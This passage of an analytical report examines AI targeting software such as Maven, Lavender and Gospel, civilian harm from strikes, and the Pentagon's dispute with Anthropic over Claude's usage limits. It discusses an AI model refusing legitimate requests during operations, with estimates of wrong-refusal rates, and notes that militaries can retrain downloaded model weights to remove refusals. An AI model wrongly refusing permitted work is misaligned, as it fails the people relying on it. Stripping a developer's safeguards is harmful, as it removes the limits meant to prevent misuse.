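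The change in the last row of the table is weak evidence that the true rate changed. The two figures represent about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the true rate had stayed the same for all four years, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly a quarter of the time.

The rules for strikes also changed in 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. His administration loosened this rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also came to use private contractors more. The Intercept (2020) dates the looser rule to March 2017, so it was already in force for about nine months of the "before" period.

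Maven may also have had little to do with many of the later strikes. Operators in Somalia soon gave up on its first version, and no public record shows how much they used the improved ones. Shabibi's claim that there is no evidence AI reduced harm therefore holds up, but the same data can't show that AI increased harm. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept's article accepts this and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role because the Pentagon so rarely discloses which strikes used it. Palantir replied that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article included no reply from the Pentagon.

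Even the number of civilian deaths is disputed. *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived Airwars page, estimates that American forces killed 91 to 167 civilians there, while the forces confirm five. The Intercept (2019) obtained a document showing that US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian harm in Somalia in 2018 and judged two credible. The Intercept also found signs that the command may have counted all men of military age as combatants.

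Airwars' own figures are also inconsistent. The minimum counts for the four years around Maven's arrival total 104, more than the low estimate of 91 for the whole campaign. The newer analysis may include incidents that Airwars left out of the older total as too weakly sourced, or Airwars may have revised its records.

### A car at Barisha and a student in Iraq

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most of the surveillance was aimed at the compound, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

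Three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press, about 300 metres from the compound, when the attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat. Barakat later described the attack to the American broadcaster NPR. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

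This account combines what Barakat told NPR in 2019 with Manson's book, which revealed Maven's role seven years later. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, treats the vehicle Maven found as the one Barakat was in. That is plausible, but the military hasn't confirmed it.

If this account is right, the software did what its developers wanted. It detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, which a test of detection accuracy would count as a success. The error came afterwards, when someone decided that the people inside were a threat. Nobody has disclosed what the commander saw or how long there was to decide. But the helicopters might never have attacked the car without the detection, so the software may have contributed to the deaths without making a mistake.

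A case from Iraq shows that the military may know little about its own use of AI. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find them. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian that night and sent his family a letter of condolence.

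According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, when reporters asked about the software, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

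The second answer undermines the first, because if the command can't tell whether AI was involved, the absence of any indication means very little. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the targeting technology. Palantir's public data model has fields for the algorithm and the reason behind a detection, and with records of that kind the command could have answered the reporters' question. But knowing that AI found the car would not explain much about al-Rawi's death, since the car may have been a correct target and he may have died because nobody saw him beside it.

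### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The best-known claims about AI targeting concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, drawing on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage had marked 37,000 as suspected militants.

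The officers said that the army had checked several hundred names, found the list about 90 per cent accurate, and then approved its use. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were wrongly listed. Some of them reportedly shared a militant's name or had a phone that had belonged to one. Others were police or civil defence workers, so the error rate also depends on whom the army counted as a militant. The 90 per cent figure does not measure how many militants Lavender missed.

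One officer told Abraham he spent about 20 seconds on each name and had "zero added-value as a human". At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The officers said the check was mostly to make sure the target was a man. This would catch very few errors if most of the people wrongly listed were also men.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and that analysts must examine each target independently. The two sides agree that Lavender exists but disagree about whether officers treated its output as a list of people to attack. Outsiders can't settle this without the system's records. No official inquiry seems to have tested either account in public, and Airwars wrote in March 2026 that Israel had never officially acknowledged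 killing civilians in an AI-assisted strike.

The Gospel is a separate system that proposes targets such as buildings. Airwars reports that Israeli officers have compared it to a "mass assassination factory" because it produced targets so quickly. The comparison does not indicate how many of the buildings were military targets.

Abraham's sources also claimed that the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one low-ranking militant. Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, argues in *Is AI already killing people by accident?* that the decision to tolerate many civilian deaths was a bigger problem in Gaza than the algorithms were. If the officers' account is accurate, even a target list with no errors would have led to many civilian deaths, because the permitted number applied to correctly identified targets too.

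### A thousand targets in a day

The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest known use of MSS in combat. CSIS writes that the platform helped the US to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, "a tenfold increase over what was possible in the pre-MSS era", but CSIS gives no baseline. The figure may come from Manson's book, though CSIS does not connect the two. In the book, an anonymous official credits computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase.

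Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, made a different comparison in an interview that Democracy Now! rebroadcast in *The AI War on Iran*. He said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 war against Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, and that this time one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Those figures imply that productivity rose 1,300 to 2,600 times, a gain so large that he may have been comparing only one part of the planning.

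Both claims are about how fast staff can prepare targets. The number struck in a day also depends on the supply of aircraft and missiles, the list drawn up before the war, and orders from above. The administration's count reached 11,000 targets by the 32nd day. After the first day, the average was a little over 320 a day, about a third of the first day's figure, although the software was still available. The first day's figure therefore probably reflects preparation and orders as much as MSS.

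Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, cites a Reuters report for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that Maven found the target, or only that someone used its map. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said humans kept final authority over what to attack and when.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of that campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of the Pentagon's investigation is a Bloomberg report based on interviews with unnamed officials, which the Los Angeles Times also published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Nearly all other coverage of the findings repeats this report, so it does not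 independently confirm them.

The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Walls and separate entrances had long divided it from the rest of the compound, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings. American databases still listed it as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. An intelligence analyst flagged some of the changes in 2019, but Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that the note went into a system not connected to the main targeting database.

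Staff then had very little time to discover the mistake because the administration's order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the period for finalising targets. In earlier conflicts, preparing a list of proposed targets and checking that each one fitted the operation's aims could take hours. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven helped cut much of this work to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and investigators concluded that they had relied on it too heavily.

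The Pentagon also has specialists who map where civilians are and suggest ways to attack that endanger them less. None of them reviewed the school. Focus, a Ukrainian magazine, reports that the Pentagon had cut these teams by about 90 per cent, and had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one. One person couldn't have examined 1,000 targets in the time available, but a full team might have noticed the school, because it operated openly.

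The false label on the school was years old, and people had failed to correct it. It stayed in the record while the software helped them work faster. The investigators' account doesn't suggest that an image detector mistook the school for a barracks. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in March that former officials were already blaming out-of-date data that people maintained. Such errors are older than AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the CIA explained that its databases had the wrong location for the building.

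Accounts of the software's role still differ. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the claim that Maven recommended the site as a target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that AI chose the school by itself. Both could be true. If Maven ranked the site highly, it directed people's attention there as well as carrying an old record. The Pentagon's report might settle this, but it was still unpublished in late October.

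Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, it added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Zee News reports that, according to a person familiar with the tools, they had already found some anomalies. This suggests a similar check could have helped before the war. It isn't known how many anomalies the tools found, how many were real, or whether the tools would have flagged the school. A simpler rule might have flagged it, such as sending any site back for review if nobody had confirmed its use in the past year.

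The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, and said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. In September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A White House spokeswoman responded that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

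### The case for better protection

Minab can also serve as an argument for more software. An analyst had noted the changes to the site in 2019, and platforms like MSS are built to join separate databases. If the analyst's system had fed into MSS, a planner who clicked on the compound might have seen the note.

Supporters expect staff to make better decisions when they spend less time collecting information. Cukor told an interviewer that staff used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software cut the gathering to half their time, they could spend almost 17 times as long on analysis. The software could also compare every proposed target with the no-strike list and recalculate the expected civilian harm whenever someone chose a different weapon. People can do these checks too, but they may skip one at the end of a long shift.

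These checks depend on accurate records. A no-strike list protects a school only if the school is on it. At Minab the database listed the site as a military facility, so an estimate of civilian harm based on that entry would probably have been far too low, and could have reassured a planner who had doubts.

Palantir makes a version of this case. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March that America could now target "more precisely, more accurately, more quickly" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO*, 2026). TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), published on 18 November, the same day as the Airwars investigation, describes a focus on civilian protection that anticipates the company's challenge in a divided Washington. Neither Karp's remark nor the company's reply to Airwars includes rates of civilian harm with and without the software, and no such figures seem to be public.

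Much depends on how commanders use the time the software saves. Suppose it cuts the work on each target from an hour to six minutes. A commander could keep the same number of targets and have staff spend the other 54 minutes looking for schools, or could order ten times as many targets and leave no extra time. By the officials' account, the opening of the Iran campaign was much closer to the second.

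An increase in the number of strikes can also outweigh a reduction in civilian deaths per strike. If software halves the average number of civilians who die per strike, but the number of strikes rises tenfold, five times as many civilians die. Supporters could argue that the software might still save lives by ending a war sooner or deterring an enemy from starting one. The first effect depends on how long the war would otherwise have lasted, and nobody can count the deaths that deterrence prevented.

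### Why harm is harder to measure than speed

Targeting software can log the time of each detection, approval and order, so staff can work out on the same day how fast they were. Finding out who died can take longer, because it may require people on the ground, often in territory the attacker doesn't control, and then agreement about which of the dead were civilians. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Pentagon report that accepted these deaths in Yemen only in the year after the strikes.

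Mistakes that someone catches are even less visible. The researcher Heidy Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that a language model mistranslated an Arabic word for "payment" as "payload". She said this added people to a targeting list, but someone noticed in time. A count of civilian deaths would not include this incident, although more can be learned about the software from it than from many strikes.

Even with good counts, it is easy to blame or credit the software for the effects of something else. Suppose a force makes 200 strikes, half under strict rules and half under loose ones. Strikes harm civilians 10 per cent of the time under the strict rules and 25 per cent under the loose ones, whether or not anyone uses the software. The software arrives at about the same time as the loose rules, so most strikes that use it fall under them. The numbers in the table are invented.

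| Rules | Strikes with software | Of these, harmed civilians | Strikes without software | Of these, harmed civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| Loose | 80 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 21 (23%) | 110 | 14 (13%) |

In each row, the risk is the same with and without the software, although the totals make it look nearly twice as high with the software. In Somalia, the rules and the software changed within a year of each other, and the published counts give only the totals.

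Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports on a study of 884 air operations that linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes and to the time of day. Attacks at night did the most harm. A former Pentagon official explained that a suspect is easier to find at home at night, when the family is there as well. Software that made it easier to find people at home could therefore increase harm to civilians even if it identified everyone correctly.

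To separate these effects, investigators would need a record of each strike showing what the software proposed, which version was running, which rules applied, who approved the attack and how long they took. They would also need to know the weapon used, the time of day and the number of people nearby, and to have an independent finding on who died. They could then compare similar strikes under the same rules. The cleanest test would be to introduce the software in some units months before others, provided nothing else changed between them.

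They would also have to count strikes that would not have happened without the software, which may include the one at Barisha. Harm per strike can be lower with the software even as these extra strikes raise the total harm.

To detect a rise in harmful strikes from 14 to 20 per cent by the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 600 strikes in each group. The Airwars comparison for Somalia has 217 in all. The Iran campaign had enough strikes, but if Maven supported almost all of them, there are very few others to compare them with. Investigators could still compare targets whose records had been recently confirmed with those whose records were old, or targets reviewed for hours with those reviewed for minutes. No current rule requires them to make these comparisons, and Hudson points out that the Pentagon has no rule that would force a pause, an independent audit and a public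 account after grave harm to civilians.

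## Who owns and configures the software

Much of what an investigator would want to know after a strike depends on the software's settings, including which version was running and who had permission to approve. People chose these settings, often months earlier and in another building. In the launcher example, a higher threshold cut the number of false flags by about 90 but meant the software missed ten more launchers. Whoever set that threshold may never have seen a target, but may have affected more attacks than any officer at the approval screen.

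### What a force can change without the supplier

When a force runs a company's software on its own servers, control over the settings tends to divide roughly like this:

| Setting | What the force can usually do itself | What it may need the supplier for |
|---|---|---|
| Detection threshold | Raise or lower it, and count the flags before and after | Error rates at the new threshold, if the supplier holds the test images |
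| Permissions | Decide who may confirm, approve or cancel | Repairing a flaw that lets users get round them |
| Default ranking | Choose which factor the list sorts by | Changing how the software calculates the ranking |
| Model version | Delay an update or go back to an older version | Retraining or repairing the model |
| Logs | Decide what to keep and who may read it | Recording something the software doesn't yet capture |

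No public document shows how the Pentagon and Palantir divide these settings in the Maven Smart System (MSS). The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* cites a Marine Corps message that describes the platform as government-owned but contractor-operated and says the Pentagon owns the data and interfaces. Owning the interfaces should make it easier for the Pentagon to connect another company's detector, but it probably doesn't let the Pentagon rewrite Palantir's code, because it licenses MSS as commercial software. Units can build some functions themselves with Maven Logic, which CSIS says requires no programming.

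A supplier's software update can change a unit's results even if the unit leaves its settings alone. Suppose the unit has set the threshold at 80, where the detector flags 1 per cent of harmless vehicles. The supplier then installs a version that gives everything higher scores, so the same threshold flags 5 per cent. Among the 9,950 harmless vehicles in the launcher example, false flags rise from about 100 to about 500. The unit could catch this by running both versions on the same labelled images before switching, if it has such images and the right to delay the update.

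Default rankings can matter just as much. Suppose officers choose between two weapons in each of 1,000 strikes, and in 200 of those strikes the faster weapon endangers more civilians. Officers take the first option 90 per cent of the time. If the software lists the faster weapon first, they choose it in 180 of the 200 strikes, but if it lists the safer one first, they choose the faster one in only 20. Changing the default therefore changes the weapon used in 160 strikes, even though officers were always free to choose either one.

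A force could treat such a change like an order and record who made it, why, and what a test showed. Central Command couldn't tell reporters whether AI had helped select a target in Iraq, so it probably couldn't say who had set the threshold.

### Palantir and the Maven contracts

In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir $480 million over five years to extend MSS to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as transport. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reports that Palantir also agreed to integrate AI from other firms. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling, the most it may spend, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

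MSS had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The number of users doubled about every seven months, slightly slower than the six months Palantir claims. Having an account doesn't mean that someone uses the software often or for targeting. But the Pentagon has come to rely on MSS in place of older tools. Its AI chief says MSS has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

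On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered that MSS become a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. He wrote in a memo that the change, due by the end of September, would provide stable funding, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). He also ordered that oversight of MSS move to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office within 30 days, and asked Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, to consider placing MSS permanently in a possible CJADC2 programme office.

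The AI office has since become the Super Intelligence Office, whose mission is to enable an "SI-First" military, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The same office therefore has to promote the use of this kind of software and oversee its main example, which could make it slow to publish an unflattering error rate.

A program of record still needs money from Congress. The Pentagon's request for $2.3 billion in fiscal 2027 covers both MSS and the Joint Fires Network, a companion battle-management platform, so it doesn't show how much Palantir would receive. In November Congress had not yet passed the year's defence spending. According to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections had put the administration's larger defence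 plans in doubt.

NATO has used its own version, MSS NATO, since 2025. Britain has a separate partnership with Palantir worth up to £1.5 billion, according to heise online's *Palantir*.

Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people are responsible for choosing and approving targets. Critics reply that the software has already narrowed and ranked the options by the time a person decides. Both can be true, because a person can have the authority to decide while the software influences the decision. In the default-ranking example, officers chose all 1,000 weapons, but the default changed 160 of the strikes. Some of that influence may belong to the customer. If an Army officer set the default, the officer changed those strikes, not Palantir. Outsiders can't tell who set it without a record.

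### How the dispute over Claude began

The most public dispute over control of MSS has been about the language model inside it. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and MSS used its model Claude for language functions.

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still banned two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

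The two sides describe the limits differently. Anthropic says in a court filing that it agreed to drop every restriction except those two, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Michael told CNBC in November that the company's terms also rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. He may have been describing Anthropic's general terms or an earlier stage of the talks.

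An American raid in January that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, made the disagreement worse. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid, according to a senior official cited in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic called the question routine. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael recalled wondering what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" during the next fight.

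On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". The company refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves that label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The laws define a supply-chain risk differently, which helps explain why the company won one case and lost the other.

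| | First law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Second law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Position in late November | Court order against the designation still in force | Anthropic's request for a rehearing undecided |

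Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record supporting the government's actions "slim". Lin found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company.

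The second law covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority in Washington read "manipulate" broadly, to include the way Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but held that motive didn't matter under this law.

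On this reading, a supplier can be a risk even if it can't access the model after delivery, because training has already shaped the model's behaviour. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before a designation, but the majority thought this did not affect the outcome.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In its petition to the full court, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor.

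On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, but other federal agencies may still use Claude.

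### Which models now serve MSS

On 10 September Michael said that MSS had moved off Claude "months ago" and that its users now had newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. He said users liked ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). No published test supports this, and Michael had an interest in making the switch look successful.

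Accounts of the timing differ. The Pentagon told the BBC on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, several people familiar with the matter said the department had used Claude as recently as the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in MSS. Perhaps most MSS users had switched while some older functions still ran on Claude, but no public record confirms this.

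The switch could be slow. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reports that Palantir had built prompts and workflows in MSS with Anthropic's tools. Somebody has to check that each one still works with a new model. The replacement also needs security approval before it can run on a classified network.

Users also have to adjust to a new model. Scientific American points out that every model fails in its own way, so an analyst who has learned where Claude goes wrong can't rely on that knowledge with ChatGPT. The differences between models in Drinkall's simulations suggest that the new model may also draft plans that allow more harm to civilians, which a survey of users' preferences wouldn't reveal.

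### Should a supplier be able to limit military use?

Supporters of the Pentagon's position argue from accountability, since voters can remove a government for the way it fights but can't remove a company's board. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, says a company can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Supporters also argue that commanders who plan around a tool need it to work, and that a supplier that hasn't seen the intelligence is badly placed to judge a particular operation.

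Supporters of Anthropic's position can reply that stating a limit before a sale is not a veto, because the Pentagon remains free to buy another product or do the work without AI. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and have good reason not to sell it for those uses. "Any lawful use" may also rule out very little. US policy does not require a human in the loop, so the new terms could permit autonomous weapons that the old ones banned, and the customer's own lawyers would usually decide what is lawful.

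Part of the disagreement is about whether limits should be written into the contract or trained into the model. The military can see a contractual ban in advance and plan around it, but a refusal trained into a model is harder to predict. If a model wrongly refused one in 1,000 legitimate requests and staff made 20,000 a day, they would get 20 wrong refusals a day. Most would take a minute to resolve by rewording the request, but one could come during an urgent strike. Michael described a fear of such a refusal, not an actual one in combat. The Pentagon could measure the rate of wrong refusals by testing each model on realistic requests, and would need to test its new suppliers' models too.

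Testing would not settle whether a company should be able to ban a use of its software altogether. If several suppliers compete, one company's ban does little to hinder the military and may do little to prevent the use, because another company can take the work. If there is only one supplier, its ban could block an operation that an elected government has ordered. Michael has said that relying on a single model is a mistake for the Pentagon, whether or not it has a dispute with Anthropic.

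Two other companies limited their roles in the Pentagon's drone Orchestrator challenge without a similar dispute. Google withdrew on 11 February, although its entry was among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google has since agreed to provide its technology on classified networks, so it was not refusing all military work.

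OpenAI joined two of the selected defence companies, but two unnamed people said its technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) says OpenAI's technology would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targeting. Even with these limits, the software can still affect where an attack goes, for instance by transcribing a grid reference incorrectly.

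### Security flaws and missing controls

Permissions and logs are useful only if the software enforces them. In September 2025 an Army technology official rated an early version of Next Generation Command and Control "very high risk". Anduril was building the battlefield system with Palantir and other companies. The official's memo, which Reuters and Breaking Defense reported on in October, said the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or confirm that the software was secure. One outside application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that the Army still had to assess.

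Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot of the programme. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army said it had already dealt with the most serious problems. Prototypes often have such flaws, and the memo may show that the Army's security checks were working. The public can't check the repairs, but the Army was confident enough to continue. In October 2026, Anduril announced a further award of up to $1.8 billion.

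In the launcher example, missing permissions would let any user relabel the truck, even one who wasn't a qualified image analyst. Without logs, nobody could find out who had done it. An enemy who stole one soldier's password could therefore remove a real launcher from the map or put a clinic on the target list. Palantir's reply doesn't fully address this, because a flaw in a connected application can expose the shared data even if the main platform is sound.

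GAO's 2025 audit found other obstacles to connecting the services' command systems. Restrictive rules kept the services from sharing data, and the services often didn't know what others had learned from experiments. A single platform such as MSS could reduce both problems. It would also make a flaw or an outage more damaging, because there would be fewer separate systems to fall back on. If one in 10,000 accounts were compromised on a platform with 100,000 users, an attacker could get in through any of ten accounts.

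### Europe's debate about relying on Palantir

Poland agreed in November 2026 to pay about $300 million over five years for MSS, which its forces will call Saturn. Its defence minister says the Polish military alone will hold "all of the keys, servers and information", according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. The ministry also says Palantir will not be able to read military data or control the system remotely.

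These terms address the risk that a foreign company could read Poland's plans or switch off its software, but they don't enable Poland to repair or improve the software on its own. If Palantir stopped sending updates, perhaps because the US government ordered it to, Saturn could probably keep running for a while. But new security flaws would go unrepaired, and detectors would become outdated as enemy equipment changed. The American court's reasoning about Claude applies here too, since a supplier without remote access has still decided how the product behaves.

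Protesters marched in Warsaw before the signing to demand an independent audit of the risks. Elsewhere in Europe, France's domestic intelligence service is switching from Palantir to a French supplier, Spain reportedly plans to let a military intelligence contract with Palantir expire, and Denmark has reportedly told its forces to stop negotiating for MSS. These reports come from VietNamNet's *Ba Lan đặt cược vào công nghệ AI chiến trường của Mỹ* ("Poland bets on American battlefield AI"), which relies partly on the Russian state broadcaster RT. RT has an interest in playing up divisions between Europe and the US, although the reports about Spain and Denmark originated with newspapers in those countries.

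Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in Europe, has said that Europe will have to accept some dependence on American technology. He has a commercial reason to say so, but a replacement for MSS would take time to build and test. If a country gives up the system before the replacement is ready, its analysts may have to go back to copying data between screens.

Helsing, a German company, offers one alternative. It sells attack drones and military software, including an intelligence platform called Clarity, which it says remains under European authority. That would reduce the risk of an order from Washington, but a force would still depend on its supplier, particularly if it buys its drones and its command software from the same company. The American firm General Catalyst led some of Helsing's investment rounds, so the company's funding is not purely European. Thales of France and Saab of Sweden are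 also developing or investing in command software.

### Ukraine's state-run Delta

Ukraine has gone further towards owning its command software. Volunteers started Delta, and the defence ministry now runs it. The software combines reports from drones, satellites, sensors and troops on one map, which soldiers can open on a laptop or phone. In August 2025 the ministry said it was introducing Delta at every level of the armed forces.

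Because the state controls the code, it can add a feature when front-line units ask for one, and no supplier can forbid a use. The ministry also has to find the programmers, pay for repairs and answer for flaws. Attackers still target state-owned software. In December 2022 hackers sent Delta users false messages about security certificates to try to install software that would steal their files.

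Ukraine also remains dependent on foreign companies. The government allowed Delta to run on cloud servers abroad, where Russian missiles can't easily reach them, and many units connect through SpaceX's Starlink satellites. Those units could lose access to Delta if SpaceX cut the connection, even though Ukraine owns the software. Ukraine uses Palantir's software as well. Karp, the company's chief executive, said in 2023 that it was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, a claim outsiders can't verify.

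### What is documented about Chinese command software

China's forces publish far less about their software. Most of the available evidence comes from research papers, procurement notices and foreign intelligence assessments. The Pentagon's annual reports on China describe a concept called "multi-domain precision warfare", in which networks and AI help commanders find weak points in an enemy's forces and strike them. Its aim resembles that of CJADC2, but the concept alone is not evidence of how much working software China has.

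The South China Morning Post reported in 2024 that researchers at a Chinese military college had built an "AI commander", confined to the laboratory, that could take the top role in simulated wars. In 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed a system using China's DeepSeek language model could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Their claim is not enough to judge the quality of the assessments. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is also no combat record to compare with those of MSS and Delta.

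Reuters also found Chinese military procurement notices that mentioned DeepSeek. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. A military that has the weights can keep one version for years, retrain it to stop refusing requests and run it on a closed network without telling the developer. American and European forces can do the same with any model with downloadable weights. The developer then has almost no way to enforce limits on use, and the force has to find and fix the model's faults itself.

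## Laws and military rules on human control

A software supplier's terms limit only its own product, but international humanitarian law applies to every attack in an armed conflict, whatever software the attacker uses. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out these duties most fully. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts the core duties as binding customary law.

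### Duties in planning and deciding an attack

The Protocol's main rules on precautions apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the launcher example, that includes the officer who approves the strike and probably the commander who set the priorities weeks earlier. Software has no duties under the treaty, so a force can't meet these duties by delegating them to a program.

Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as they can. They may not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the direct military advantage. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

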